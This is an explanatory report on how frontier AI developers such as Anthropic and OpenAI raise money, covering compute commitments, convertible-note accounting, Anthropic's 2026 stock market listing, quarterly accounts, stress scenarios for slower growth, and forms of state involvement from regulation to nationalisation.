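# AI developers' need for money, stock market listings and state ownership

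## How AI developers raise money, and what going public and nationalisation mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Training a model and running it for customers both take very large amounts of computing capacity, or compute. Since their founding, Anthropic and OpenAI have spent more than they have earned, and outside funding has covered the difference.

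AI developers at first raised money from private investors and business partners. Now anyone with a brokerage account can invest in SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic, which followed in November. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. Some American politicians want the government to hold shares in these companies too, and a few people want it to own them outright.

### Why the money goes out first

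A data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a developer has to decide how much compute to buy well before it knows how much its customers will want. The developer usually signs a compute commitment, which is a promise to pay for capacity over several years, often even if it doesn't use it, while its customers make no matching promise. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

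Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. A developer commits to buying $100 billion of compute a year. It plans to spend half on inference, which means running finished models for customers, and half on training. It expects the inference half to support $150 billion of revenue, which would leave a profit of $50 billion. If customers bring in only $75 billion, the developer still owes $100 billion for compute, so it loses $25 billion, and its researchers get the compute that customers don't use. The developer breaks even at $100 billion of revenue, a third below the forecast. That margin is small when the developer has to guess whether growth over a year will be closer to fivefold or tenfold. Amodei thought that a developer that bought enough compute for tenfold growth and got fivefold would go bankrupt.

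Growth causes losses even when the forecast is right and each model makes money. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the successor, and so loses $7 billion for the year.

Whether real models make money is less certain. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated the accounts for the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers) of $2 billion. Salaries, marketing and administration used up roughly all of that. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the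 launch, which GPT-5 did not earn back before newer models displaced it. These figures are educated guesses from press reports, and there is no clean way to assign research costs to a single model, since work on one feeds into the next. Still, Amodei's example depends on a model staying in demand long enough to pay for itself, and competition from rivals can shorten that time. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho do not think the losses make such models a bad investment, although somebody has to be willing to wait for the return.

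### Where the money comes from

Venture investors usually come first. They buy new shares in a private company, in lettered rounds, and hope to sell the shares later for more. Anthropic (2026) reported raising $65 billion in its Series H round of May 2026, at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The new investors got just under 7% of the company. Strategic investors want something besides the return, typically a good customer. When Anthropic went public, seven technology companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, bought about $26 billion of its shares in a separate private sale.

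Amazon, Google and Microsoft are unusual strategic investors because the developers they fund spend so much on their services. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, examined three such partnerships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025): Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment by then at more than $20 billion. In return, the cloud companies got equity, a share of revenue and what the FTC called "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the study also found that the developers had to spend large sums on cloud services, so part of the investment comes back to the investor as sales. FTC staff took no position on whether any of this broke the law.

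The arrangement is useful but awkward for the developer. These suppliers are also Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic has warned investors that they compete with it and could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Developers can also borrow. A lender normally gets no vote and no share in the company's success, but the developer must repay whatever happens. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a deal in which Broadcom accepts Anthropic's notes, a form of IOU, instead of cash rent for chips. Interest is 9% a year in normal conditions, and Anthropic adds it to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. At that rate, $100 owed becomes about $156 after five years. Other backers gain some hold over a developer, even without votes, by releasing their money in stages.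 Google can make some of its funding wait on revenue targets, and some of Amazon's depends on computing capacity.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, and it can make a company's net loss much larger than its operating loss. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its revenue, before financing and revaluation items. A net loss includes those items. When a company's value rises, the shares it may have to give its noteholders become worth more, and the company can record the increase as a loss although no cash has left. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was US$80.7 billion, largely for this reason, according to the Reuters story that AsiaOne ran as *Anthropic logged net loss of over $102b in first half of 2026* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*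 that the company's cash flow was positive over the same six months, so the net loss does not show how much cash it used up.

Public shareholders are the last group to invest and can provide the most money. SpaceX raised $75 billion from them in June 2026 and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. These shareholders cannot demand their money back from the company. To get out, they have to sell their shares to someone else, and the company keeps the cash whatever happens to the share price.

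### How a company goes public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. In the United States, a company must first register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, unless an exemption applies. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains most of the process to small investors, and Anthropic's listing is a useful example of it.

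A company can begin the process of going public by sending the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, called Form S-1, on which the staff comment. Submitting a draft does not commit the company to a listing. Anthropic submitted one on 1 June 2026 and said this gave it "the option to go public" after the review. OpenAI announced its own a week later and warned that a listing "may be a while", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

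Next the company publishes the S-1. Anthropic (2026) did this on 26 October, before the price and number of shares had been decided. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which contains the audited accounts, the plans for the money and the risk factors, which are warnings about things that could harm the company or the value of its shares. SEC staff look for missing or unclear disclosure and for conflicts with the rules, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The company and those who helped it prepare the document remain responsible for its accuracy.

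The company then meets investors in a series of meetings called the "roadshow". The underwriters, the investment banks that manage and sell the offering, ask their clients how many shares they would buy and at what price, and record the answers in an order book. The company and the underwriters use the order book to agree on a price, but their interests differ somewhat. A higher price brings the company more money and the banks a bigger fee, but the banks also have to please the clients buying the shares, who like the price to jump on the first day of trading.

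Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and the offering price was $83. The next day the shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Anthropic received none of that gain, because first-day trades are between investors. If it had sold its shares at the closing price, it would have raised about $15 billion more. But first-day prices can mislead, because founders, staff and early backers usually agree not to sell for a period, typically 180 days, which leaves eager buyers competing for a small supply.

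The underwriters hold an option, known as the greenshoe, to buy extra shares from the company at the offering price, less their discount. They first sell more shares than the main offering contains, in Anthropic's case 147 million on top of 980 million, so they owe shares they do not yet have. If the price falls, they buy the missing shares in the market, which helps to hold the price up. If it rises, they use the option to buy them from the company. Anthropic's underwriters used the whole option, which brought the company more cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) reports that this also removed the possible support for the price.

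From then on the company must publish its accounts every quarter, on Form 10-Q, and every year, on Form 10-K.

How much shareholders can do with the information depends on the type of company and share. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggests this structure could lead some investors to value the shares at a discount.

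Shares can also carry unequal votes, which lets founders control a company while owning only a small part of it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a joint company carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, while the shares Anthropic sells to strategic partners mostly carry no votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock with no economic rights. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

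### From regulation to state ownership

A government can get involved with a company in many ways. They make a rough ladder, from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets rules that a whole class of companies must follow | The SEC's registration rules for public share sales |
| Procurement | Buys the product and attaches conditions | US defence department contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, worth up to $200 million each |
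| Minority stake | Owns some of the shares, short of control | Intel, the US chipmaker, 2025: about 10% |
| Special veto share | Can block certain decisions | US Steel, 2025: a condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel |
| Conservatorship | Runs the company while shareholders keep their shares | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the US mortgage companies, 2008 |
| Full ownership | Owns and runs the company | Northern Rock, a British bank, 2008 |

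Only the bottom row of the table is nationalisation, the transfer of a company's ownership and control to the state. A public stake is a shareholding short of control, held by the government or a public fund. The fund that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026 is a borderline case, because it would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. Regulation and procurement, at the top of the table, can become "soft nationalisation", or control without ownership, when officials use contracts, orders, licences or export rules to direct what a private company does.

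A larger government stake in a company does not always bring more power over it. The US government took its Intel shares without a board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Its US Steel share is worth next to nothing as an investment, but it lets the president stop the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Governments can also offer a backstop, which is a promise to cover a company's debts or losses if it cannot. A backstop involves no shares and may cost the government nothing for years.

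### From money to conduct

Arguments for and against each kind of owner tend to rely on the same chain of cause and effect. A developer needs money, and this need determines which funders it turns to. The funder gains influence, which changes how the developer behaves, for example how long it tests a model before release.

A developer's need for money does not always give a funder influence, and influence does not always change the developer's conduct. A developer with plenty of cash can turn a funder away, and Anthropic was not short of cash when it filed to list. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. Influence also does not depend only on votes, since a supplier with non-voting shares may still decide who gets scarce chips. The hardest thing to establish is that a funder changed a developer's conduct. The FTC's list of what cloud companies are entitled to is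 good evidence of influence, but it does not show that a developer acted differently as a result. Showing that would require an actual decision, such as a release date or a safety team's budget, and some reason to think it would have been different under another funder.

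## What the leading developers earn, spend and owe

How much a developer needs its funders depends mainly on the gap between what it earns and what it spends. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic roughly covered its running costs, while OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Both have promised to pay hundreds of billions of dollars for compute, so they need to keep growing fast or find more outside money.

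Anthropic's figures come from its filings with the SEC. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its accounts comes from investor documents journalists have seen. Some of the results in the table are "adjusted", which means they leave out certain costs, mainly the shares a company gives its staff as pay.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January–March 2026 | about $5.7bn | about $4.7bn |
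| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $6.7bn | $11.6bn |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10.0bn | $17.0bn |
| Adjusted operating result, April–June 2026 | loss of $10.1bn | profit of about $2.2bn |
| Adjusted operating result, July–September 2026 | loss of $10.9bn | profit of $2.5bn |
| Operating result with stock pay included, July–September 2026 | loss of about $13.5bn | loss of $0.6bn |
| Money in hand | about $25bn in cash at the end of 2025 | $146.6bn on 30 September 2026, including a credit line |

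### OpenAI's accounts

The best evidence on OpenAI's finances is a set of figures from its audited 2025 accounts, which Zitron (2026) published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* and the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were about $34 billion, so the operating loss was $20.92 billion. Research and development cost $19.18 billion, more than the company's revenue. Serving customers cost $7.5 billion, which left a gross profit of about $5.6 billion, and sales and marketing cost slightly more than that. About half of OpenAI's spending, $17.2 billion, went to Microsoft, also one of its largest investors.

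In 2024 OpenAI lost $8.78 billion from operations on revenue of $3.7 billion. The loss grew more slowly than revenue in 2025, and has done so again in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the latest rise in revenue to newer models and products for businesses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, puts the adjusted operating loss at 109% of revenue, down from 150% in the previous quarter.

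OpenAI's adjusted loss shrank as a share of revenue between the two quarters because revenue grew faster than costs in percentage terms. In dollars, however, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with about $1.24 of extra cost. The adjusted loss also leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that drew on *The Wall Street Journal*. With stock pay included, the loss comes to about $13.5 billion.

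OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with about $50 billion of "annualised" revenue, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Fast-growing companies like this measure because it is always higher than their revenue over the past year. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that OpenAI's figure was $20 billion short of what it had told investors a month earlier, and that the gap fed speculation about a bubble.

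OpenAI has relied on very large private funding rounds to cover its losses. In February, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Some of that money will return to Amazon and Nvidia as sales.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme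 that matches employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, its operating profit would have been about $1.4 billion.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. Its adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%. Lower prices on new models and discounts for big customers reduced third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively, so Anthropic may have to forgo more revenue.

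Most of Anthropic's computing costs come from building future models. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Its existing product earns far more than it costs to run, but Anthropic cannot simply stop the research and keep the profit, because many of its customers could leave if its models fell behind those of its rivals.

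Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, so it is not the best way to compare them. Anthropic includes all sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20, one developer could record revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, while another could record revenue of $80, though both have made the same amount of money. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead in revenue, but it does not explain why OpenAI loses more than $10 billion a quarter while Anthropic is close to breaking even.

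### Why Anthropic can look both profitable and deep in loss

Headlines about Anthropic often give a far larger loss. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion. For the first nine months of 2026, it was $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An accounting adjustment made up $94 billion of the nine-month loss.

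The adjustment comes from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a start-up $10 million through a note that converts into one million shares, when the shares are worth $10 each. A year later, new investors pay $50 a share, so the first investor can now swap the note for shares worth $50 million. If the company carries the note at its current value, it shows a liability of $50 million and records the $40 million increase as a loss. The company's reported losses therefore grow as its share price rises. If the shares then fell back to $10, it would record a gain of $40 million.

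The entry reflects a real cost to the start-up's earlier shareholders. The start-up gives up $50 million of shares for $10 million of cash, so those shareholders own less of the company than they would have if it had waited and sold shares at the higher price. But this does not bring the company any closer to running out of money.

Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in its third quarter, of which $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Amazon alone invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and these notes are now converting into non-voting shares. Once a note becomes shares, the company has no debt left to revalue, so these losses should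 largely disappear from Anthropic's accounts.

Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable, citing $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, stresses that the company still has an operating loss even when paper losses are excluded. Both are right about the numbers, but Mowshowitz uses cash flow and Phillips uses operating profit. The fairest short description of the business in September 2026 is probably "close to breaking even".

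OpenAI's net loss for 2025, which Zitron put at about $38.5 billion, also includes a paper loss from a revaluation, on top of a real operating loss of $20.92 billion. The paper loss was $41.55 billion on convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), which Zitron links to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company that year. Interest and other small items reduced the total to $60.35 billion. OpenAI assigned $21.82 billion of this to outside owners of parts of the group, which left the widely reported $38.53 billion for the company itself. The operating loss is a better guide to how much the business cost its backers that year, because it excludes the paper loss and is measured before the outside owners' share is subtracted.

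### What the developers have promised to pay

Reports on compute often mix up developers' spending plans with their compute commitments. A commitment is a signed contract, while a plan sets out what a developer hopes to buy, and the developer can change it at the next board meeting.

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of compute spending. By July the projection had risen to $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported $856 billion from a presentation that same month. The presentation also projected $278 billion of cash burn (cash spent minus cash received). That was lower than earlier projections, but still two and a half times what OpenAI announced in its February funding round.

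The only tally of signed contracts comes from outside the companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with the software company Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. AIStockWire is a small newsletter, and it counts some contracts at their maximum value, so the total may be too high. OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms of most of these contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this spending it could cancel.

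Anthropic has had to disclose more. Its final prospectus lists about $900.9 billion of committed spending on compute and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months of 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Mowshowitz had put the commitments at roughly $800 billion in October, after reading the first version of the filing. The later totals include contracts signed since September. They exclude compute deals without a fixed price, also listed in the filings, which could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

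Some of the $900.9 billion is more binding than the rest. About $213.8 billion is in contracts that include a right to terminate or that will begin only if certain conditions are met. The most binding are take-or-pay contracts, under which Anthropic pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic can leave even these contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it.

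Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn reported that in June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That is less than it now earns in a quarter, and a little over 1% of what it has committed to spend. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of revenue came from customers who pay by usage. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would shift some of the risk to them.

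Anthropic's customers are free to leave, but so far they have greatly increased their spending. Rijo cites a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers of a year ago now spend around nine times as much as they did then. Because pricing is based on usage, customers pay more without signing anything when their AI agents do more work, but they can cut their bills just as easily if they find a cheaper model.

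Anthropic signs contracts that run to 2045, despite the risk of owing money for data centres it doesn't need, because short-term compute costs much more. Short-term compute lets a developer cut back whenever demand falls, but in the third quarter $5.0 billion of it helped turn Anthropic's operating profit into a loss.

### What would happen if Anthropic's growth slowed

If Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion were spread evenly over eight years, the company would owe $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by about half to cover these payments, not counting salaries.

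The even spread is misleading, though, because Anthropic has published a rough schedule. In the filing of 2 November, when the total was $895.4 billion, $69.8 billion fell due in the first twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If payments are even within each period, the yearly bill is:

| Period | Average bill per year |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $116bn |
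| 2031 to 2045 | $30bn |

So the first year is easier than the even spread suggests, and the next three years are harder. The figure for the 2030s is low only because Anthropic hasn't yet signed most of its contracts for that decade.

Estimating the effect of slower growth requires some more assumptions. Costs other than compute came to about 30% of revenue in the first half of 2026, so we assume that 70 cents of every dollar of revenue are available to pay for compute. We also assume that the contracts cover all the compute Anthropic needs, and that the company starts with roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, which is what Phillips expects it to have after its listing. Finally, we assume that it raises no more money and signs no new contracts, and we ignore interest and tax.

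| Growth in revenue | Year to September 2027 | Year to September 2028 | What happens to the $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | $1bn surplus | $9bn shortfall | Dips to about $192bn, then grows |
| 25% a year | $10bn shortfall | $42bn shortfall | Falls to about $124bn in 2030, then grows |
| None | $22bn shortfall | $69bn shortfall | Runs out in spring 2030 |
| 20% fall, then none | $32bn shortfall | $78bn shortfall | Runs out in late 2029 |

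On these assumptions, Anthropic would survive if its revenue growth slowed to 25% a year, though that would badly disappoint investors who paid for much more. If revenue stopped growing, the company would need outside help to survive. To cover the larger bill from its own revenue, it needs about $166 billion a year, or 2.4 times its current rate. Three more quarters of growth like the last one would take it well past that.

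Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so weak sales could cost Anthropic that money while it still had plenty of cash. Its share price would probably fall at the same time, so new shares would raise less. The company would also struggle to sign contracts for the next generation of data centres.

In the no-growth case, cancelling contracts could keep Anthropic from running out of money in spring 2030. If it could drop all $213.8 billion of the contracts with termination rights or unmet conditions, and the savings fell evenly across the schedule, it would end that year with about $60 billion left. This is optimistic, since some of those conditions may be outside Anthropic's control and suppliers might charge for an early exit.

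The example's largest weakness is that it treats Anthropic's growth as independent of other companies' growth. If demand for AI stalled or a price war broke out, OpenAI would suffer too, and suppliers such as Oracle would also be trying to rent out unwanted data centres, so Anthropic could not count on reselling its spare capacity at a good price. On the other hand, the example assumes the company can't cut staff or renegotiate its contracts, and it would surely try both long before insolvency.

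OpenAI has not published a payment schedule, so the same calculation isn't possible, but OpenAI starts from a weaker position. A year without growth would cost Anthropic little, whereas OpenAI would keep losing money at the present rate. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter works out at about $44 billion a year. Not all of that is cash, but if it were, February's $110 billion would last two and a half years, not counting the coming rise in OpenAI's compute bill.

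### Rivals with richer parents, and a nervous market

Google DeepMind and xAI don't have to raise money on their own. Google can fund DeepMind, its AI laboratory, from its advertising and cloud businesses. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, can fund xAI with earnings from rocket launches and satellite internet, and with the money from its listing in June. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, so it earns money from the growth of one of xAI's competitors.

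A rich parent company makes a laboratory less dependent on outside investors, but doesn't remove the need for them. In 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, Axios reported. Unlike investors in a stand-alone laboratory, Google's investors are lending to, or buying shares in, a company with large profits from other businesses, so they can get their money back even if they are wrong about AI.

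All of these companies faced more nervous investors in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web (2026) in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...*. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

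The European Central Bank raised a related worry that month about large technology companies' commitments that did not appear as debts on their balance sheets. It estimated that these exceeded $4 trillion in the second quarter, EconoTimes reported. A long contract to rent a data centre can strain a company's finances just as a loan would, but American accounting rules don't always require the company to record it as a liability. The bank drew parallels with the dot-com and subprime bubbles but did not conclude that AI was in a bubble.

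Anthropic still completed a record offering two weeks after the fall in share prices. The fall matters more for OpenAI, which has larger losses to cover and has yet to list. Falling share prices also affect the suppliers. Some are relying on contracts with these two developers to build data centres, and they need investors to believe the developers will be able to pay.

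## The case for listing on the stock market

People who favour listing argue that a frontier developer needs more money than private backers can keep providing, and that public shareholders are safer to depend on than a few cloud companies or foreign governments. They also expect wider benefits, because a listed company has to publish its accounts and ordinary people can own part of it. The listings of 2026 support the argument about money fairly well. They give less support to the idea that investors will judge the company closely, partly because index funds buy the shares without assessing it.

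### Money and the frontier

At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that training and running models has a very large upfront cost, so the companies at the frontier are "just going to need access to capital". She thought the public market was "very well suited to that", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*.

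Anthropic's supporters also argue that someone will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part, so it is better if the leading developers include some that take the dangers seriously. Those developers can study risks that appear only in the strongest models and show rivals that careful practices are affordable, and governments are more likely to listen to them. But staying in the lead costs hundreds of billions of dollars, which a careful developer has to raise. *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 Anthropic essay, sets out much of this argument. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, recalls that Amodei has long called the hoped-for result a "race to the top" on safety standards.

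Some evidence supports the idea of a race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. But Anthropic was then private and a small fraction of its present size, so it had influence without a stock market listing. Its supporters can fairly answer that staying at the frontier has since become far more expensive.

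The safety argument is also hard to separate from the commercial one. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the S-1 is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. A company that cared only about profit would raise money for the same reason. Some people who used to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt no longer do. Nine days after the listing, Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company is losing allies in the safety movement that helped to create it.

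### How the listings went

In June 2026 Axios counted three American companies that might go public that year at a value of more than $1 trillion, which no company had done on an American exchange. Two of them went ahead with their listings.

SpaceX listed first, in June, at a value of $1.77 trillion. Including the extra shares its underwriters had an option to buy, it raised $85.7 billion, nearly three times the record set by the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019. The shares fell below their offering price about a month later. The listing is an imperfect test of whether public investors will fund frontier AI, because SpaceX also has rocket and satellite internet businesses.

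Anthropic's listing was a cleaner test. The company first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough for it to raise both the number of shares and the price (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), and on 18 November it offered 980 million shares at $83. That came to $81.3 billion, about a third more than the original plan would have raised at the middle of its price range. The underwriters' option took the total to $93.5 billion. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" basis, which counts existing shares and those that staff and others have a right to receive.

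Some of this money went to existing shareholders rather than to Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced that they were selling almost $2 billion worth of stock, or 23.6 million of the 980 million shares. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

Anthropic's first two weeks of trading were rough. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) describes the early fall, and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) covers the recovery.

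| Date (2026) | Share price | |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Offering price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade; the price peaked at $115.10 and closed just above $97 |
| 20 November | $87.28 | During trading |
| 24 November | $82.78 | First fall below the offering price |
| Week of 23 November | $73.85 | Lowest price so far |
| 30 November | $106.45 | First close above $100 |
| 3 December | about $121 | 46% above the offering price |

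The last price comes from *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), on the German site FinanzNachrichten. Earlier the same day the shares had reached a record of $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). From the low to 3 December, the company's fully diluted value rose from about $1.3 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Investors had the same quarterly accounts throughout, so opinions about the company or the market must have changed much faster than the facts in its filings.

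The wider market explains some of this. Between 6 October and 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 17.9% and Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, according to a chart in Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Anthropic's record offering succeeded during this sell-off, which is the best evidence for the view that public markets are the deepest source of money. But Reuters reported that many other companies postponed their offerings to 2027, so a less popular developer could be unable to sell shares to the public when it needs money most.

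Private investors can provide sums of this size too. OpenAI's $110 billion round in February was larger than Anthropic's offering. But all of it came from three companies, and few others could invest that much. A developer that needs as much again a year or two later has to return to the same investors or sell shares to the public.

Two much smaller Chinese developers went public in Hong Kong months before the American companies. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, listed on 8 January 2026 and raised about $560 million. MiniMax, a Shanghai company known for its chatbot and video apps, listed the next day and raised about $620 million. Zhipu's shares rose about 13% on their first day, and MiniMax's doubled. Investors wanted the shares even though both companies had small revenues and losses several times as large.

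These listings show that a developer can go public long before it is close to breaking even, which is encouraging for OpenAI. They provide little evidence about whether stock market investors will fund frontier AI development, since the two companies together raised about an eightieth of what Anthropic raised. Zhipu was also attracted by the prospect of a different kind of owner. The United States had put it on a trade blacklist a year earlier, and its private backers included investment funds owned by Chinese city governments.

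### Depending less on suppliers and states

Public shareholders do not sell chips or rent out data centres, so they have no reason to favour one supplier over another. They are also too numerous to negotiate private terms. A cloud company that puts $10 billion into a private round can ask for exclusive rights or a promise to use its chips, while someone who buys $10,000 of shares on the Nasdaq gets the same terms as everyone else who buys that class of share.

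The figures for 2026 support this argument. Anthropic's strategic partners bought $26 billion of its shares at the public price of $83. *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026) gives the total raised, including those purchases, as $119.5 billion, so the partners provided a little over a fifth of the money. In OpenAI's February round, two suppliers, Amazon and Nvidia, provided nearly three-quarters. Anthropic's partners hold non-voting shares, which generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

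Anthropic still depends on the same companies for its computing capacity. Its share of the new money, about $118 billion before fees, would cover its existing compute contracts for around 17 months if it had no revenue. Most of those payments would go to its partners and their competitors. A developer with cash can choose between suppliers more freely, but only if more than one has capacity to sell.

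Supporters of listing also want AI developers to depend less on foreign governments for money. In July 2025 *Wired* published a memo in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. He was unhappy that this would probably enrich authoritarian rulers, but he thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without their money. A listing can partly resolve this dilemma. State funds can still buy shares on the exchange, but Anthropic no longer has to court them, and they cannot ask for special terms in return.

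### Scrutiny, and the investors who don't look

Before Anthropic published its S-1, even professional analysts had to guess at its costs. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) inferred from data on computing that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 44%. If the margin had turned out to be below 35%, the analysts would have cut their valuation of the company by 70% to 81%.

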